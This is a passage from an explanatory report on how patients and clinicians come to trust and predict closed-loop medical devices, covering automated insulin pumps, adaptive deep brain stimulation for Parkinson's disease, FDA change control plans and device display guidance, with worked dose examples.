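The main reason is the delay explained earlier. Someone who doses before eating gives the insulin time to start working, which the system cannot do if no one announces the meal. Users therefore have good reason to trust the system less at mealtimes than at three in the morning. Even so, all 11 found meals easier and less stressful because they no longer had to count carbohydrate. Patients can accept a somewhat worse result in exchange for less work, so their choice is weak evidence of how accurate they think the device is.

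Steady aerobic exercise tends to lower glucose, while very intense effort or weight training can raise it. Users of the UK hybrid system could tell it that they were about to be active, but not how hard they would be working, so the algorithm could not distinguish a brisk walk from a hard training session. Several wanted to give it more information, and one adult wished for a button to indicate whether the day would be busy or lazy.

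Control-IQ has an exercise mode with a higher glucose target, but many of the Scottish users weren't sure when to use it. They had highs and lows during or after activities as mild as gardening. One recalled that nearly everyone at a coffee morning for people in the study mentioned trouble with exercise.

Users trusted the system to handle activity they had not planned. One adult in the UK study said that when they moved about more than usual and forgot to change the pump's settings, the system automatically cut the insulin and prevented low blood sugar.

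### Decades of doing it by hand

People who have managed diabetes for a long time have kept themselves alive by paying attention, and they find it hard to stop. A 33-year-old man on the fully closed loop told Lakshman and colleagues that after many years "you think you're the only person who can control it", even if you are not controlling it well. Everyone in that trial had an HbA1c of at least 8%, so the device did not have to be very good to improve on their own control.

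A device must perform better to earn the trust of people who already control their glucose well. A pump that keeps glucose in range 70% of the time is a big improvement for someone who manages 50% alone, but worse for someone who manages 80%. Most of the South African adolescents already had good control of their diabetes when they got the device, so their initial scepticism was partly a reasonable question about whether it could do as well as they did.

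The Scottish users had lived with diabetes for almost 30 years on average, and their accounts suggest two obstacles to handing over control. Some liked being in control or wanted a perfect score, and one admitted to making adjustments out of a little vanity about the percentage of time in range. Others gave a correction out of habit as soon as their glucose began to rise, which one blamed on 40 years of practice.

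Good evidence about the pump could persuade someone who doubts it, but it won't do much for someone who already trusts the pump and still reaches for it by reflex. Lawton and colleagues therefore recommend training diabetes staff in behaviour change as well as teaching patients how the system works.

### How stepping in makes control worse

The simplest way to do harm is to dose twice for the same high. Take the simplified patient from the earlier example, for whom one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110. The sensor reads 200, and 1.2 units from the device's recent doses have yet to act. Those units will bring glucose down to 140, so the patient needs only 0.6 more. A worried user who looks at the reading alone calculates

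(200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units

and gives it. The patient now has 3.0 units of active insulin, which lower glucose by 150, to 50 mg/dL. That is dangerously low, and although the device can stop its background insulin, the extra dose is already in the body.

Intervening manually can also disrupt the system's tuning. One adult in the UK study gave extra corrections when the system seemed slow, then realised that this made it harder for the algorithm to work out how much insulin was needed. A parent who kept stepping in to prevent lows said glucose control improved a lot after they stopped.

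Leaving out information about food has a similar effect. A Scottish user ate small snacks without entering them or taking insulin for them, but began taking small doses after staff explained that the gaps made the data confusing. Another user panicked when their glucose fell sharply after meals and turned the system off. Staff advised them to enter the carbohydrate in their meals more precisely.

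Users judged all this in hindsight, without knowing how the same weeks would have gone without the interference. The parent stopped intervening at about the time the algorithm had gathered more data, so some of the improvement would probably have come anyway. The arithmetic of double dosing is stronger evidence that overriding can do harm, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Some interventions help. In the UK study, most patients who trusted the closed loop still preferred to work with it, typically stepping in after a mistake of their own. Only a minority stepped back and let it run, which researchers had assumed people would do once they trusted it. One adult who saw glucose climbing after an uncounted cream cake would use the pump's dose calculator to give a correction, and rely on the closed loop to allow for the extra insulin. This user was acting on information that the algorithm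 did not have. In contrast, the parent who intervened during the school holidays acted mainly out of fear, and knew less than they thought about what the system was doing.

### The people who gave up the MiniMed 670G

Nearly all the patients described so far came to trust their device. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid system on the market, had a very different record outside trials.

According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, users of the MiniMed 670G had to enter the carbohydrate in each meal and calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports that, among children aged 7 to 13, the pump dropped out of automatic mode an average of 5.8 times per child per week. Prolonged high glucose was among the main causes, so the automation often stopped when a child's glucose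 was already too high.

Young people with type 1 diabetes in ordinary care used the automatic mode of their artificial pancreas less over time. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that they spent 65.5% of the time in automatic mode in the first month and 51.2% by the sixth. Ten of them gave it up within three months and another 18 by six months. A conference abstract by Berget describes 93 young people over a full year, but they are probably the same group, so its results do not independently confirm these.

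Adults seem to have done better. The trade news site the limbic covered a US study of 276 people. Most of those who quit were under 26, while people aged 60 and over used the automation 85% of the time throughout the year. Two reviews, *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* and *Closed-loop systems*, cite another group in which a third of users stopped within a year. *Closed-loop systems* calls them adults, though about a third were under 18.

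Two studies give some idea of the losses with newer or different systems. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of an open-source system, and *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, from July 2026, followed 80 children and adolescents.

| System and users | Period | Share who stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
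| 670G, young people | 6 months | 30% | Healio |
| 670G, probably the same young people | 12 months | 49% | Berget |
| 670G, children and adults | 12 months | 33% | *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* |
| 670G, all ages | 12 months | 20%, and 9% used it only now and then | the limbic |
| Loop, open-source | 6 months | 3% confirmed, at most 14% | *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* |
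| Newer tubeless system, ages 6 to 18 | 6 months | 5% (4 of 80) | *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* |

These rows do not all measure the same thing. The four young people on the tubeless system gave up pumps and went back to injections, mainly because they found the device hard to accept. Many who stopped automation on the 670G could keep using it as an ordinary pump.

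People quit the 670G mostly because of the effort it required. *Closed-loop systems* lists sensor error alerts and too many calibrations, finger-prick tests and alarms. Nefs adds trouble with supplies and reimbursement, discomfort from wearing the devices, and disappointment when glucose did not improve as much as people had hoped. Few of these complaints are about the algorithm choosing bad doses, so a teenager can be sick of the pump while still believing that it doses well.

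Berget's figures are consistent with this. Automatic mode needs a working sensor, and the young people used their sensors 78% of the time in month 1 but only 55% by month 12. While they were using the sensor, automatic mode ran about 88% of the time in month 1, 80% in month 6 and 85% in month 12. Most of the decline in automatic mode use therefore came from using the sensor less, though they may have taken it off because automatic mode had tired them out.

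Medtronic's next system, the 780G, lets users adjust the glucose target and gives correction doses automatically. In a direct comparison, it produced fewer alerts than the 670G, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*. Some newer sensors need no routine calibration. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that users of the 780G, Control-IQ and two other systems spent a median of over 80% of the time in closed loop.

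That is a large improvement, but such figures can make a system look better than it is if people who quit are missing from the data. In the Loop study, 77 people stopped sending data within six months. Fifteen confirmed that they had quit, but nobody knows whether the other 62 did. Users also still get alarms. One of the Scottish users of Control-IQ counted 35 in a single day and was ready to put the system in the bin.

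### Whose experience the interviews record

The interview samples are too small and selective to show that almost everyone comes to trust automated insulin delivery within a few weeks. They range from five people to 32, and most came from trials, whose volunteers tend to be keen on the technology and get far more help than ordinary patients. Six of the 15 adults and adolescents with diabetes in the UK study had already taken part in a closed-loop trial. The researchers in South Africa chose their five adolescents because they were doing well.

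People who quit early are mostly missing from these interview studies. Suppose 100 people start on a system, 30 give it up within six months because they don't trust it, and the other 70 trust it. A researcher who interviews only current users at six months will find that all of them trust the system, although only 70% of the people who started do. Hagan and colleagues' study has this problem because they interviewed people who had used a hybrid system for at least six months. The Māori interviews are a rare exception, as they included one child who had withdrawn from the trial after 12 weeks.

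Other patients never even try the automation. Nefs cites a demographically diverse group of adults in which 31% of those with an automated system never turned the automation on. Interviews about learning to trust the automation don't explain why these people never used it.

The interviewer may also affect what patients say. In the Māori study, the interviewer was a Māori researcher, which may have helped people speak freely, but she was also a clinical expert on the trial team, which may have made it harder to complain. In the UK study and the fully closed-loop study, the interviewers had no part in the participants' clinical care.

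The Scottish study comes closer to routine care, because its participants came from health service waiting lists and got the standard training. But they also had support from research nurses. Many said they would have struggled without it, and one thought they might have given up a bit. A clinic that provides the same pump with less follow-up should probably expect more people to quit than the interviews suggest.

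The evidence on older people mostly shows how much they use these devices. Use of the 670G was high and steady among people over 60, but we know little about what they thought of it, because the oldest person in the Scottish study was 62 and the oldest on the fully closed loop was 66. Their use may reflect trust, more regular days, or patience with alarms.

All these interviews were with people who have type 1 diabetes or with their families. People with type 2 diabetes often start insulin late in life, after years on tablets. They might find it easier to hand over dosing because they aren't used to doing it themselves. But they would also have less experience recognizing a wrong dose, and could end up relying on the device without first spending time checking its decisions.

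## Whether a device that changes can still be predicted

A patient who has watched a device for several weeks knows how it behaves, but that knowledge is useful only while the behavior stays the same. Closed-loop devices change what they deliver throughout the day. Some also retune themselves, and manufacturers sometimes replace the software.

Predicting an adaptive device can mean knowing each action in advance, such as the dose an insulin pump will give at 3:10. It can also mean knowing the limits on its actions, such as the most insulin the pump could give in an hour. A device's individual actions can be very hard to predict even when its limits are easy to predict.

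### Which kind of prediction users need

Patients usually need to know the range a device will stay within. Someone sleeping with an insulin pump does not care whether the next dose is 0.3 or 0.5 units, but does need to be sure that it cannot be 15. It is hardly possible to predict every dose exactly, because each one depends on a sensor reading that has not been taken yet. With a fixed-rate pump, both the exact dose and its range are predictable, but only because the pump does not adjust to the patient's glucose.

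People need to predict a device's next action when they are about to act themselves. An insulin user considering an extra dose has to know what the pump is about to give, or both may treat the same high blood sugar. An anaesthetist about to inject a drug that lowers blood pressure should know that a closed-loop controller will respond by speeding up its own infusion. Even then, they usually need to know only the direction and rough size of the response.

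Bounds help only if the patient could tolerate every action within them for as long as it might last. Bounds of 0 to 25 units at a time would do little to protect someone who needs one unit. Limiting the treatment also doesn't necessarily limit its effect. In the earlier example of a sensor that read too high, the pump gave only 0.6 units, which was still too much.

### A current that follows a brain signal

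Adaptive deep brain stimulation is a good test of whether bounds are enough, because the patient cannot see or feel most of what the device responds to. Conventional stimulation for Parkinson's disease sends a constant current through electrodes deep in the brain. Patients also take medication, whose effect rises and falls during the day, so a fixed current can be too weak before a dose and too strong after it. Too little stimulation leaves patients slow and stiff, and too much can cause involuntary movements (dyskinesia).

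The adaptive version records the brain's electrical activity through the same electrodes that deliver the current. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works on Medtronic's Percept implant. The device measures the strength of brain rhythms in a narrow band, usually within the beta range of about 13 to 30 cycles a second. Beta activity tends to be strong when medication has worn off and weak when medication or stimulation is working.

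The implant compares this signal with thresholds using fixed rules, not machine learning. In dual-threshold mode, it raises the current while the signal is above an upper threshold, lowers it while the signal is below a lower one, and holds it steady in between. These changes are slow. By default, an increase takes 2.5 minutes and a decrease takes 5 minutes. In single-threshold mode, the implant uses one threshold and moves between the lowest and highest permitted current in a quarter of a second. In this mode, a signal from one side of the brain can change the current on both sides.

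A patient can therefore almost never predict the current at a given moment, but a clinician sets its minimum and maximum. In the main trial of the device, clinicians set up dual-threshold mode as follows.

| Setting | Medication | How the clinician finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the current | Worn off | Highest safe constant current that controls symptoms with few side effects |
| Lower limit on the current | Working | Lowest constant current that still controls symptoms |
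| Upper signal threshold | Worn off | Average signal over 30 seconds with the current at its lower limit |
| Lower signal threshold | Worn off | Average signal over 30 seconds with the current at its upper limit |
| Speed of change | Not specified | Starts at the default, then anywhere from 1 to 10 minutes in each direction |

Earlier studies set a clear lower limit of zero for the current. In at least one of them, Stanslaski and colleagues note, this sometimes left patients with too little treatment, and their symptoms came back. The trial therefore set each patient's lower limit at a current that still gave acceptable relief.

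The range within which an adaptive device varies its current can be very narrow. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) followed eight patients who used the commercial version of this treatment in dual-threshold mode. Among those who stayed on it and kept the same electrode contact, the lower and upper limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 milliamps, compared with a constant 2.04 milliamps before. The current could go roughly 11% above the old setting or 16% below it. A patient who had been comfortable with the old setting would already know quite a lot about how the new one could feel.

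### How the tuning goes wrong

Patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits to find those limits, and one needed 13. In 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit at the first follow-up visit, which made the stimulator predictable but meant it had stopped adapting.

On one patient's right side, the current stayed at its upper limit for most of the day because the signal rarely fell below the lower threshold of 110 on the device's scale. Clinicians fixed this by raising the lower threshold to 250 and the upper one from 270 to 500. A signal of 200, which would previously have left the current unchanged, now lowers it.

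Short tests were a poor guide to how the device behaved at home. For one patient, the thresholds that clinicians set from recordings in the clinic were too high, so the current stayed at its lower limit while the patient still had symptoms. Busch and colleagues recommend using several days of recordings from home instead. In three hemispheres, the signal also drifted over several days, and the clinicians had to keep adjusting the thresholds.

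A more worrying problem is that walking or involuntary movements can contaminate the recording and look like strong beta activity. The implant then raises the current, which can worsen the involuntary movements and contaminate the recording further. In one patient, clinicians confirmed that walking was producing false readings. They switched to the signal from the less affected side, made the device wait 3.6 seconds before reacting, and lowered the upper limit on the current. The first two changes made a wrong response less likely, and the lower limit reduced the harm one could do.

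### What the ADAPT-PD trial found

The largest test of the device is ADAPT-PD, whose results appeared in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). The trial enrolled 68 people in the US, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Participants began with a baseline period on their usual settings, and clinicians then spent up to two months tuning the adaptive modes. Participants who tolerated both modes spent 30 days on each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one mode used that one. Dual-threshold mode was tried by 40 people and single-threshold mode by 35.

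Participants kept diaries of their "on" time, the hours when their symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. The goal was for at least half of them to do about as well as on continuous stimulation, and 91% did so in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode. However, the researchers added the cut-off for success after the fact, and it allowed a participant to lose up to two hours of this time a day. The trial therefore supports the claim that most participants did not get much worse, but it does not show that they got better.

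In dual-threshold mode, 22 people had more good time than with continuous stimulation and 13 had less. In single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse (reviewed in Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*). Nobody can yet reliably predict who will benefit, so a clinician can tell a patient the highest and lowest current the implant will deliver, but not whether the patient's days will improve.

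The results also call for caution because about a third of those enrolled were left out of the analysis, either because they could not tolerate the adaptive modes or because their signal was too poor. Participants knew when they were moving from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and only the choice between the two adaptive modes was hidden, so hope may have affected what they recorded in their diaries. Of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase, 44 continued with adaptive stimulation, but those who preferred continuous stimulation had already left.

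The safety results were better. All but one of the side effects linked to stimulation cleared up during tuning, and the device caused no serious adverse events through long-term follow-up. Parkinson's stimulation treats symptoms, so a poor setting usually means a few bad hours, though abrupt loss of stimulation can be dangerous in rare cases. Participants who felt the adaptive mode was not working could pause it themselves, which returned the implant to their old continuous settings rather than switching it off. This is probably the most reassuring feature of the design, because patients already know how those settings feel.

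The FDA approved the system in February 2025, according to Medtronic (2025), before a journal had published the trial's results. The approval covers patients who already have a Percept device as well as new patients.

### What patients and clinicians say about control

Ethicists have worried that a device that changes brain stimulation by itself could weaken a person's sense of control. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the participating researchers, who work on adaptive stimulation, also raised issues of patient autonomy and control over stimulation. One suspected that patients would mind the device adjusting their mood or anxiety more than a tremor, because a mood feels like part of oneself rather than a fault in the body.

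Patients with Parkinson's seem less troubled, though the best evidence comes from conventional stimulators. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, recruited 52 people before surgery and questioned them again three and six months later. Patients' desire to control the settings fell, contrary to the researchers' expectations, while their sense of control over their lives rose. Some gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings, including one who said, "I want the doctor to do it." Among those with complete interviews, the share giving such reasons rose from 54% before surgery to 77% at six months.

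That patient was happy to leave the settings to a doctor, which is different from leaving them to an algorithm. The study suggests that people care more about being able to move and get on with life than about choosing the current. However, Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of ADAPT-PD participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good time on it. They may have valued steadier days or feeling more in control, which the diaries did not measure. They may also have liked the idea of the newer treatment.

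Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, interviewed ten people who had turned down a place in trials of adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Their main reasons were practical, but a few did not want to be the first to try the technology. That concern is sensible, because the first users cannot rely on anyone else's experience to predict what the device will do.

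The clinician's job changes from adjusting the current to supervising the signal that sets it and the limits on it. Many clinicians already use the implant's recordings to inform their own decisions, though they may not be ready to let the signal set the current. In *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson’s disease in India*, 42 of 50 clinicians surveyed used the sensing features, and the most common purpose of a recording session was to help choose electrode contacts.

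### An insulin pump that tunes itself

The brain stimulator follows rules that a clinician has tuned, and the patient can ask the clinician what the limits are. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an automated insulin delivery system from the US company Beta Bionics, does most of its own tuning. The FDA cleared it in May 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over.

Most insulin pumps require background rates, carbohydrate ratios and a correction factor at setup, but the iLet requires only the user's body weight. It then keeps adjusting its background insulin, corrections and meal doses according to how the user's glucose has responded. The user announces each meal as breakfast, lunch or dinner and indicates whether it is usual, smaller or larger, without counting carbohydrates.

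Clinicians can no longer set the background rates, the carbohydrate ratios or the correction factor, and the user cannot give a correction dose by hand. They can still choose between a few glucose targets. If a patient keeps going low after lunch, the clinician can raise the target or ask how the patient has been announcing lunch, but cannot directly reduce the lunchtime dose. These limits remove many opportunities for human error, along with the usual ways of correcting the device's errors.

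The main evidence is a randomised trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022). For 13 weeks, 219 people were assigned to use the iLet and 107 to continue their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose monitor. Average HbA1c, a blood measure of longer-term glucose, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Time with very low glucose was about the same in both groups. There were 17.7 severe lows per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

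*The Insulin-Only Bionic Pancreas Pivotal Trial Extension Study*, also from 2022, followed 90 people from the comparison group who then switched to the iLet for 13 weeks. Their average HbA1c fell from 7.7% to 7.1%. This supports the earlier result, although the extension had no comparison group of its own.

Both studies show that a pump can start from body weight and do reasonably well for the average user, but not that the user can predict its doses. Someone who announces a usual breakfast on two Mondays a month apart may get two different doses because the device has adapted in between. The device should work this way, but the user has to understand that "usual" refers to a habit, and that a misleading announcement can affect both the current meal and later ones.

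An invented learning rule, which is not the iLet's own, shows how. Suppose a patient needs 6 units for a normal breakfast and the pump starts at 4. After each breakfast it estimates how much insulin the meal really needed, and moves the next dose halfway towards that figure. The doses go

4 → 5 → 5.5 → 5.75

and approach the right answer quickly. Then the patient eats a double breakfast, which needs 12 units, and announces it as usual. The next dose becomes

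5.75 + (12 − 5.75) ÷ 2 ≈ 8.9 units

The next morning the patient eats normally and gets 2.9 units too many. At 50 mg/dL per unit, the figure used in the earlier dose calculation, that would lower glucose by about 145 mg/dL more than intended. This is enough to cause a severe low unless the device cuts its background insulin in time.

If the pump also has a rule that the breakfast dose may change by no more than half a unit a day, the dose rises only to 6.25 units after the double breakfast, and the error is about 12 mg/dL. The pump learns a little more slowly, in this example taking four steps instead of three to get from 4 to 5.75 units. The user still cannot predict tomorrow's exact dose, but knows that it will be within half a unit of today's.

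### When the maker replaces the rules

Unlike personalisation, which happens gradually in one patient, an update can change how thousands of devices behave, including ones already implanted. Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that clinics can wirelessly switch on the adaptive software for more than 40,000 patients who already have a Percept implant. A patient who agreed to surgery for a constant current could now receive an adaptive one without another operation.

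In that case a clinician has to tune the new mode, so the patient at least knows that something has changed. An update to an insulin algorithm may be much harder to notice. The pump looks the same and the patient's settings may carry over, but three weeks of uneventful nights under the old version are weaker evidence about the next night. How much weaker depends on what the maker changed, which the patient usually cannot tell, and some updates also introduce faults.

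FDA normally expects a company to seek a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a company to get certain changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for FDA to review
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
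- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing deals with those risks

If FDA authorises a company's plan for changing a device, the company can make the planned changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan's protocol. For example, a plan to retrain a meal detector on new data could require the new version to miss no more meals and raise no more false alarms than the old one on a fixed set of test cases. If the new version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. Adding a new group of patients, such as toddlers, would need a separate review unless the plan covered it.

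The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for software that uses artificial intelligence in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025. The law also covers other medical devices, which matters because most closed-loop devices use conventional algorithms. In August 2024, the agency published draft guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

A change control plan limits how a device can change between versions, much as a dose limit restricts its next action. Nobody knows exactly what the next version will do, but the plan specifies what kinds of change it may contain and what tests it must pass. These limits are only as good as the tests, so a plan that checks only average glucose control could allow a version that works worse for a minority. If a fifth of users lose five percentage points of time in range and everyone else gains five, average time in range still rises by three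 points.

### Performance that differs over time and between hospitals

Hatherley, who argued that people can rely on AI but not trust it, wrote *Diachronic and Synchronic Variation in the Performance of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems* (2023) with Robert Sparrow. The paper is about medical systems that keep learning from new data after hospitals start using them. The performance of such a system can change over time, so a study from last year may not describe how well it works now. Performance can also differ between places, because each copy learns from different patients.

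Both kinds of variation make informed consent harder, because a doctor who tells a patient how well the system works may be describing an earlier version or another hospital's. They may also be unfair, since two patients with the same illness could get better or worse treatment from nominally the same product. A doctor who has learned when to doubt the system in one hospital could misjudge it after moving to another.

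Doctors also change over time and differ between hospitals. Nobody calls this a reason to stop them learning, but it is a reason to monitor both doctors and devices. A harmful change can also spread faster and further through devices, since a bad software version can reach every user within days, while a surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients.

Freezing a device's software would not keep its performance constant. For brain stimulators used in Parkinson's disease, Koeglsperger and colleagues say that clinicians need to review the thresholds periodically because the brain signal changes with medication, disease progression and long-term stimulation. A stimulator with frozen thresholds would gradually become less suited to its patient. The choice is therefore often between planned, tested changes to the software and unplanned changes in performance as the patient changes.

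A company can also let the software learn in the laboratory, test the result and then release one version to everybody. This mostly prevents differences between copies, but the software can still change over time. FDA's guidance on change control plans also allows companies to propose local changes, which differ between sites or even between patients, as long as the plan describes them. A hospital that buys such a device should find out whether its plan includes local changes.

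The argument applies only partly to the closed-loop devices in use today, because their makers rarely let them learn in the open-ended way that Hatherley and Sparrow have in mind. But a pump that tunes itself to each user already varies from one person to the next by design. Two people can reasonably get different doses if both stay in range. The variation is a problem when it affects how well the device works, which can only be found by comparing results across users and versions.

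### Limits that hold whatever the algorithm does

Several safeguards can limit what a device does even when its calculations are hard to follow. They matter most for learned controllers, which may be opaque, but conventional devices use them too.

The simplest limit is a cap on the dose. The FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop drug-delivery devices describe how the design respects the drug's labelling, including the maximum rate and the total amount over time. Both limits are necessary. The blood-pressure controller described earlier could not exceed 60 mL an hour, but if it got stuck at that rate, it would deliver 480 mL over an eight-hour operation without breaking the limit. A cap on the total would stop it much sooner.

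Limits on the rate of change deal with brief errors. Take a stimulator with a range of 0.58 milliamps, the average in Busch and colleagues' study, and assume that it needs 2.5 minutes to cross that range. If a burst of movement produces a false signal for ten seconds, the current rises by

0.58 × 10 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.04 milliamps

which the patient would probably not notice. In single-threshold mode, the same burst could take the current all the way to its upper limit. But a slow ramp does not protect against an error that lasts. If the patient goes for a 15-minute walk and the false signal continues, the current reaches the upper limit anyway, and from then on only that limit protects the patient. Slow ramps also delay the right response, so they suit a device that follows medication over hours better than one that has to catch a sudden fall in blood pressure.

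Counting the drug already given prevents a controller from stacking doses, as the earlier insulin calculations showed, but the device can count only the doses it has recorded. If a user injects 3 units with an insulin pen and does not enter them in the pump, the pump's count is 3 units too low, and its next correction could be too large by the same amount. The count also depends on an assumption about how long insulin lasts, which may be wrong for a particular person or day.

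The remaining safeguard is a set of clear rules for when automatic control may start and when it must stop. FDA calls these entrance and exit criteria. It recommends that makers define them for each automated mode, show them to the user on the device's display, and make sure that switching between algorithms does not disrupt the treatment. ADAPT-PD had a strict entrance criterion that required participants to have a brain signal of at least 1.2 microvolts on one or both sides before trying adaptive stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that continuous stimulation should remain the default where no reliable signal exists.

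Exit criteria need as much care, because the person who takes over has to continue from whatever the device has already done. FDA's definition includes information about the state of the patient and device and the treatment delivered. Suppose a blood-pressure controller has been infusing at 45 mL an hour when it hands control back to a nurse. If the nurse doesn't know the rate and restarts at 10, the patient's pressure may fall within minutes, even though the controller stayed within its limits.

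## What the device shows its users, and what explanations do

A nurse who takes over from a blood-pressure controller needs to know how fast the drug was running. If the rate looks odd, she may also want to know why the controller set it. The doctor who decided to use the controller wanted to know how well it had worked in similar patients. People call all three kinds of information "transparency", although a device can provide one without the others.

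Operational transparency means that users can see what the device is doing now, which mode it is in, and why the mode changed. An explanation gives the reasoning behind a particular decision, such as the forecast that led an insulin pump to give a correction dose. Disclosure of testing means that people can find out who tried the device, under what conditions and with what results. A controller's screen might clearly show every rate change even though its maker keeps the algorithm secret and publishes no trial results.

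| Person | What they mostly need | When they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient at home | Current mode, recent doses, what to do next | Within seconds, perhaps half asleep |
| Bedside clinician | Current rate, how it has changed, reason for any change of mode | Within seconds or minutes |
| Prescriber | Test results, who took part, which settings can be changed | Before choosing the device, and at follow-up |
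| Investigator after an incident | Full record of readings, doses and user actions, and how the algorithm works | Days or months later |

Clinicians seem to want more explanation for some decisions than for others. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of software that predicts what will happen to patients, one nurse thought that a suggestion about which bed to use needs less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which could be confused with another lung disease. Another nurse said junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, because they are still learning. Both nurses were talking about people who still have a decision to make, whereas an insulin pump often sets the dose while its user is asleep.

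### What FDA recommends for the display

Most of FDA's advice on the interface of closed-loop devices concerns operational transparency. The agency counts a lack of it among the hazards that automation itself can create, alongside flawed algorithms and automation bias (believing automated information without checking it). It recommends that the interface:

- show the current mode, and enough about earlier ones to prevent confusion
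- give the reason when the mode changes, with the information a user needs to step in
- show how much treatment the device is delivering and how much it has already delivered
- warn users when the device nears its safe limits or can no longer control the measurement

Users need to know why a device has changed modes because the right response depends on the reason. If automatic insulin delivery stops because the sensor has lost its signal, the user should do a finger-prick test. If it stops because the tubing is blocked, the user needs new tubing and probably an injection.

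The amount delivered can reveal a problem that the measurement hides. Take the simple blood-pressure rule described earlier, which runs the pump at 30 mL an hour when pressure is on target and at its maximum of 60 when pressure is 10% too low. Suppose the target is 75 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), the monitor's alarm sounds below 65, and the patient starts to bleed. When pressure has fallen to 70, which is 6.7% below target, the rule gives

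infusion rate = (10 + 6.7) × 3 ≈ 50 mL per hour

The infusion reaches its maximum at 67.5 mmHg, so the alarm stays silent until the controller can't increase the infusion any further. A nurse who looks only at the pressure sees that it is slightly low. If the display also shows that the infusion has risen from 30 to 50 mL an hour, she has a reason to look for bleeding.

FDA warns that a device can mask a patient's decline by making treatment changes that nobody notices to hold a measurement steady. Without the device, the monitor's alarm or the need for a higher dose might have alerted the staff. FDA's example of a limit that warrants a warning, which also fits this case, is a delivery rate that stays at its maximum for longer than expected without bringing the measurement to its target.

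Users may misunderstand a display even when it shows the right information. FDA therefore recommends that makers also check whether users can interpret the treatment from the display and whether they understand how the device enters and leaves each mode.

### One night with an insulin pump

The following example is invented, but its pump follows rules like those of Control-IQ, described earlier. The pump acts on a glucose forecast for 30 minutes ahead and gives only 60% of each correction dose it calculates. Its preset background rate is 0.8 units an hour. The user went for a long run in the evening and did not enter it.

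| Time | Sensor reading | Forecast | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 190 | 200 | Gives a correction of 0.72 units |
| 01:30 | 124 | 104 | Cuts background insulin from 0.8 to 0.4 units an hour |
| 02:10 | 96 | 68 | Stops background insulin |
| 02:40 | 80 | 62 | Background insulin stays off; the user wakes and eats sugar |
| 03:10 | 94 | 104 | Restarts background insulin at 0.4 |
| 03:40 | No signal | None | Continues at 0.4 |
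| 04:00 | No signal | None | Ends automatic control and returns to 0.8 |

At 02:40 the reading of 80 is within the target range, but the pump has already stopped all insulin and the forecast is still falling. The pump cannot reduce insulin any further, so only the user can prevent a low, by eating. She needs to see the forecast and that insulin has stopped, because the reading alone would look reassuring.

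The change at 04:00 is easier to miss. The pump doubles the background insulin while it has no readings, even though she was nearly low an hour earlier. If the signal doesn't return until 06:30, the pump will have delivered 2.0 units since 04:00, instead of 1.0 at the reduced rate. At 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra unit would eventually lower her glucose by another 50 mg/dL.

She would learn none of this from a message that read only "automatic mode off." FDA discusses a very similar case, in which a sensor comes loose and the device continues at a preset rate. The agency recommends showing the reason for the switch, how much drug the device gave in automatic mode, the history of the patient's measurements and how to fix the problem. When automatic control resumes, the device should also prompt the user to enter any treatment she gave herself in the meantime, because the pump has to count any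 insulin she injected at five in the morning.

In the morning she may want an explanation. Why did she nearly go low after the pump had deliberately held back part of the correction? At 23:00 it had 0.6 units of active insulin to take into account, and it calculated

(200 − 110) ÷ 50 − 0.6 = 1.2 units, of which 60% is 0.72

With that dose she had 1.32 units of active insulin, which should have lowered her glucose by 66, to 134. If the run made each unit lower glucose by 90 instead of 50, the 1.32 units would have lowered it by about 119, to 81, which is close to the 02:40 reading.

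This explanation is useful because she learns from it that she should enter her next run. It would have been little help at 02:40, when she needed to know to eat. She can't learn from the display or the explanation how often evening runners go low on this pump, because working that out requires data from many users.

### What patients want to know

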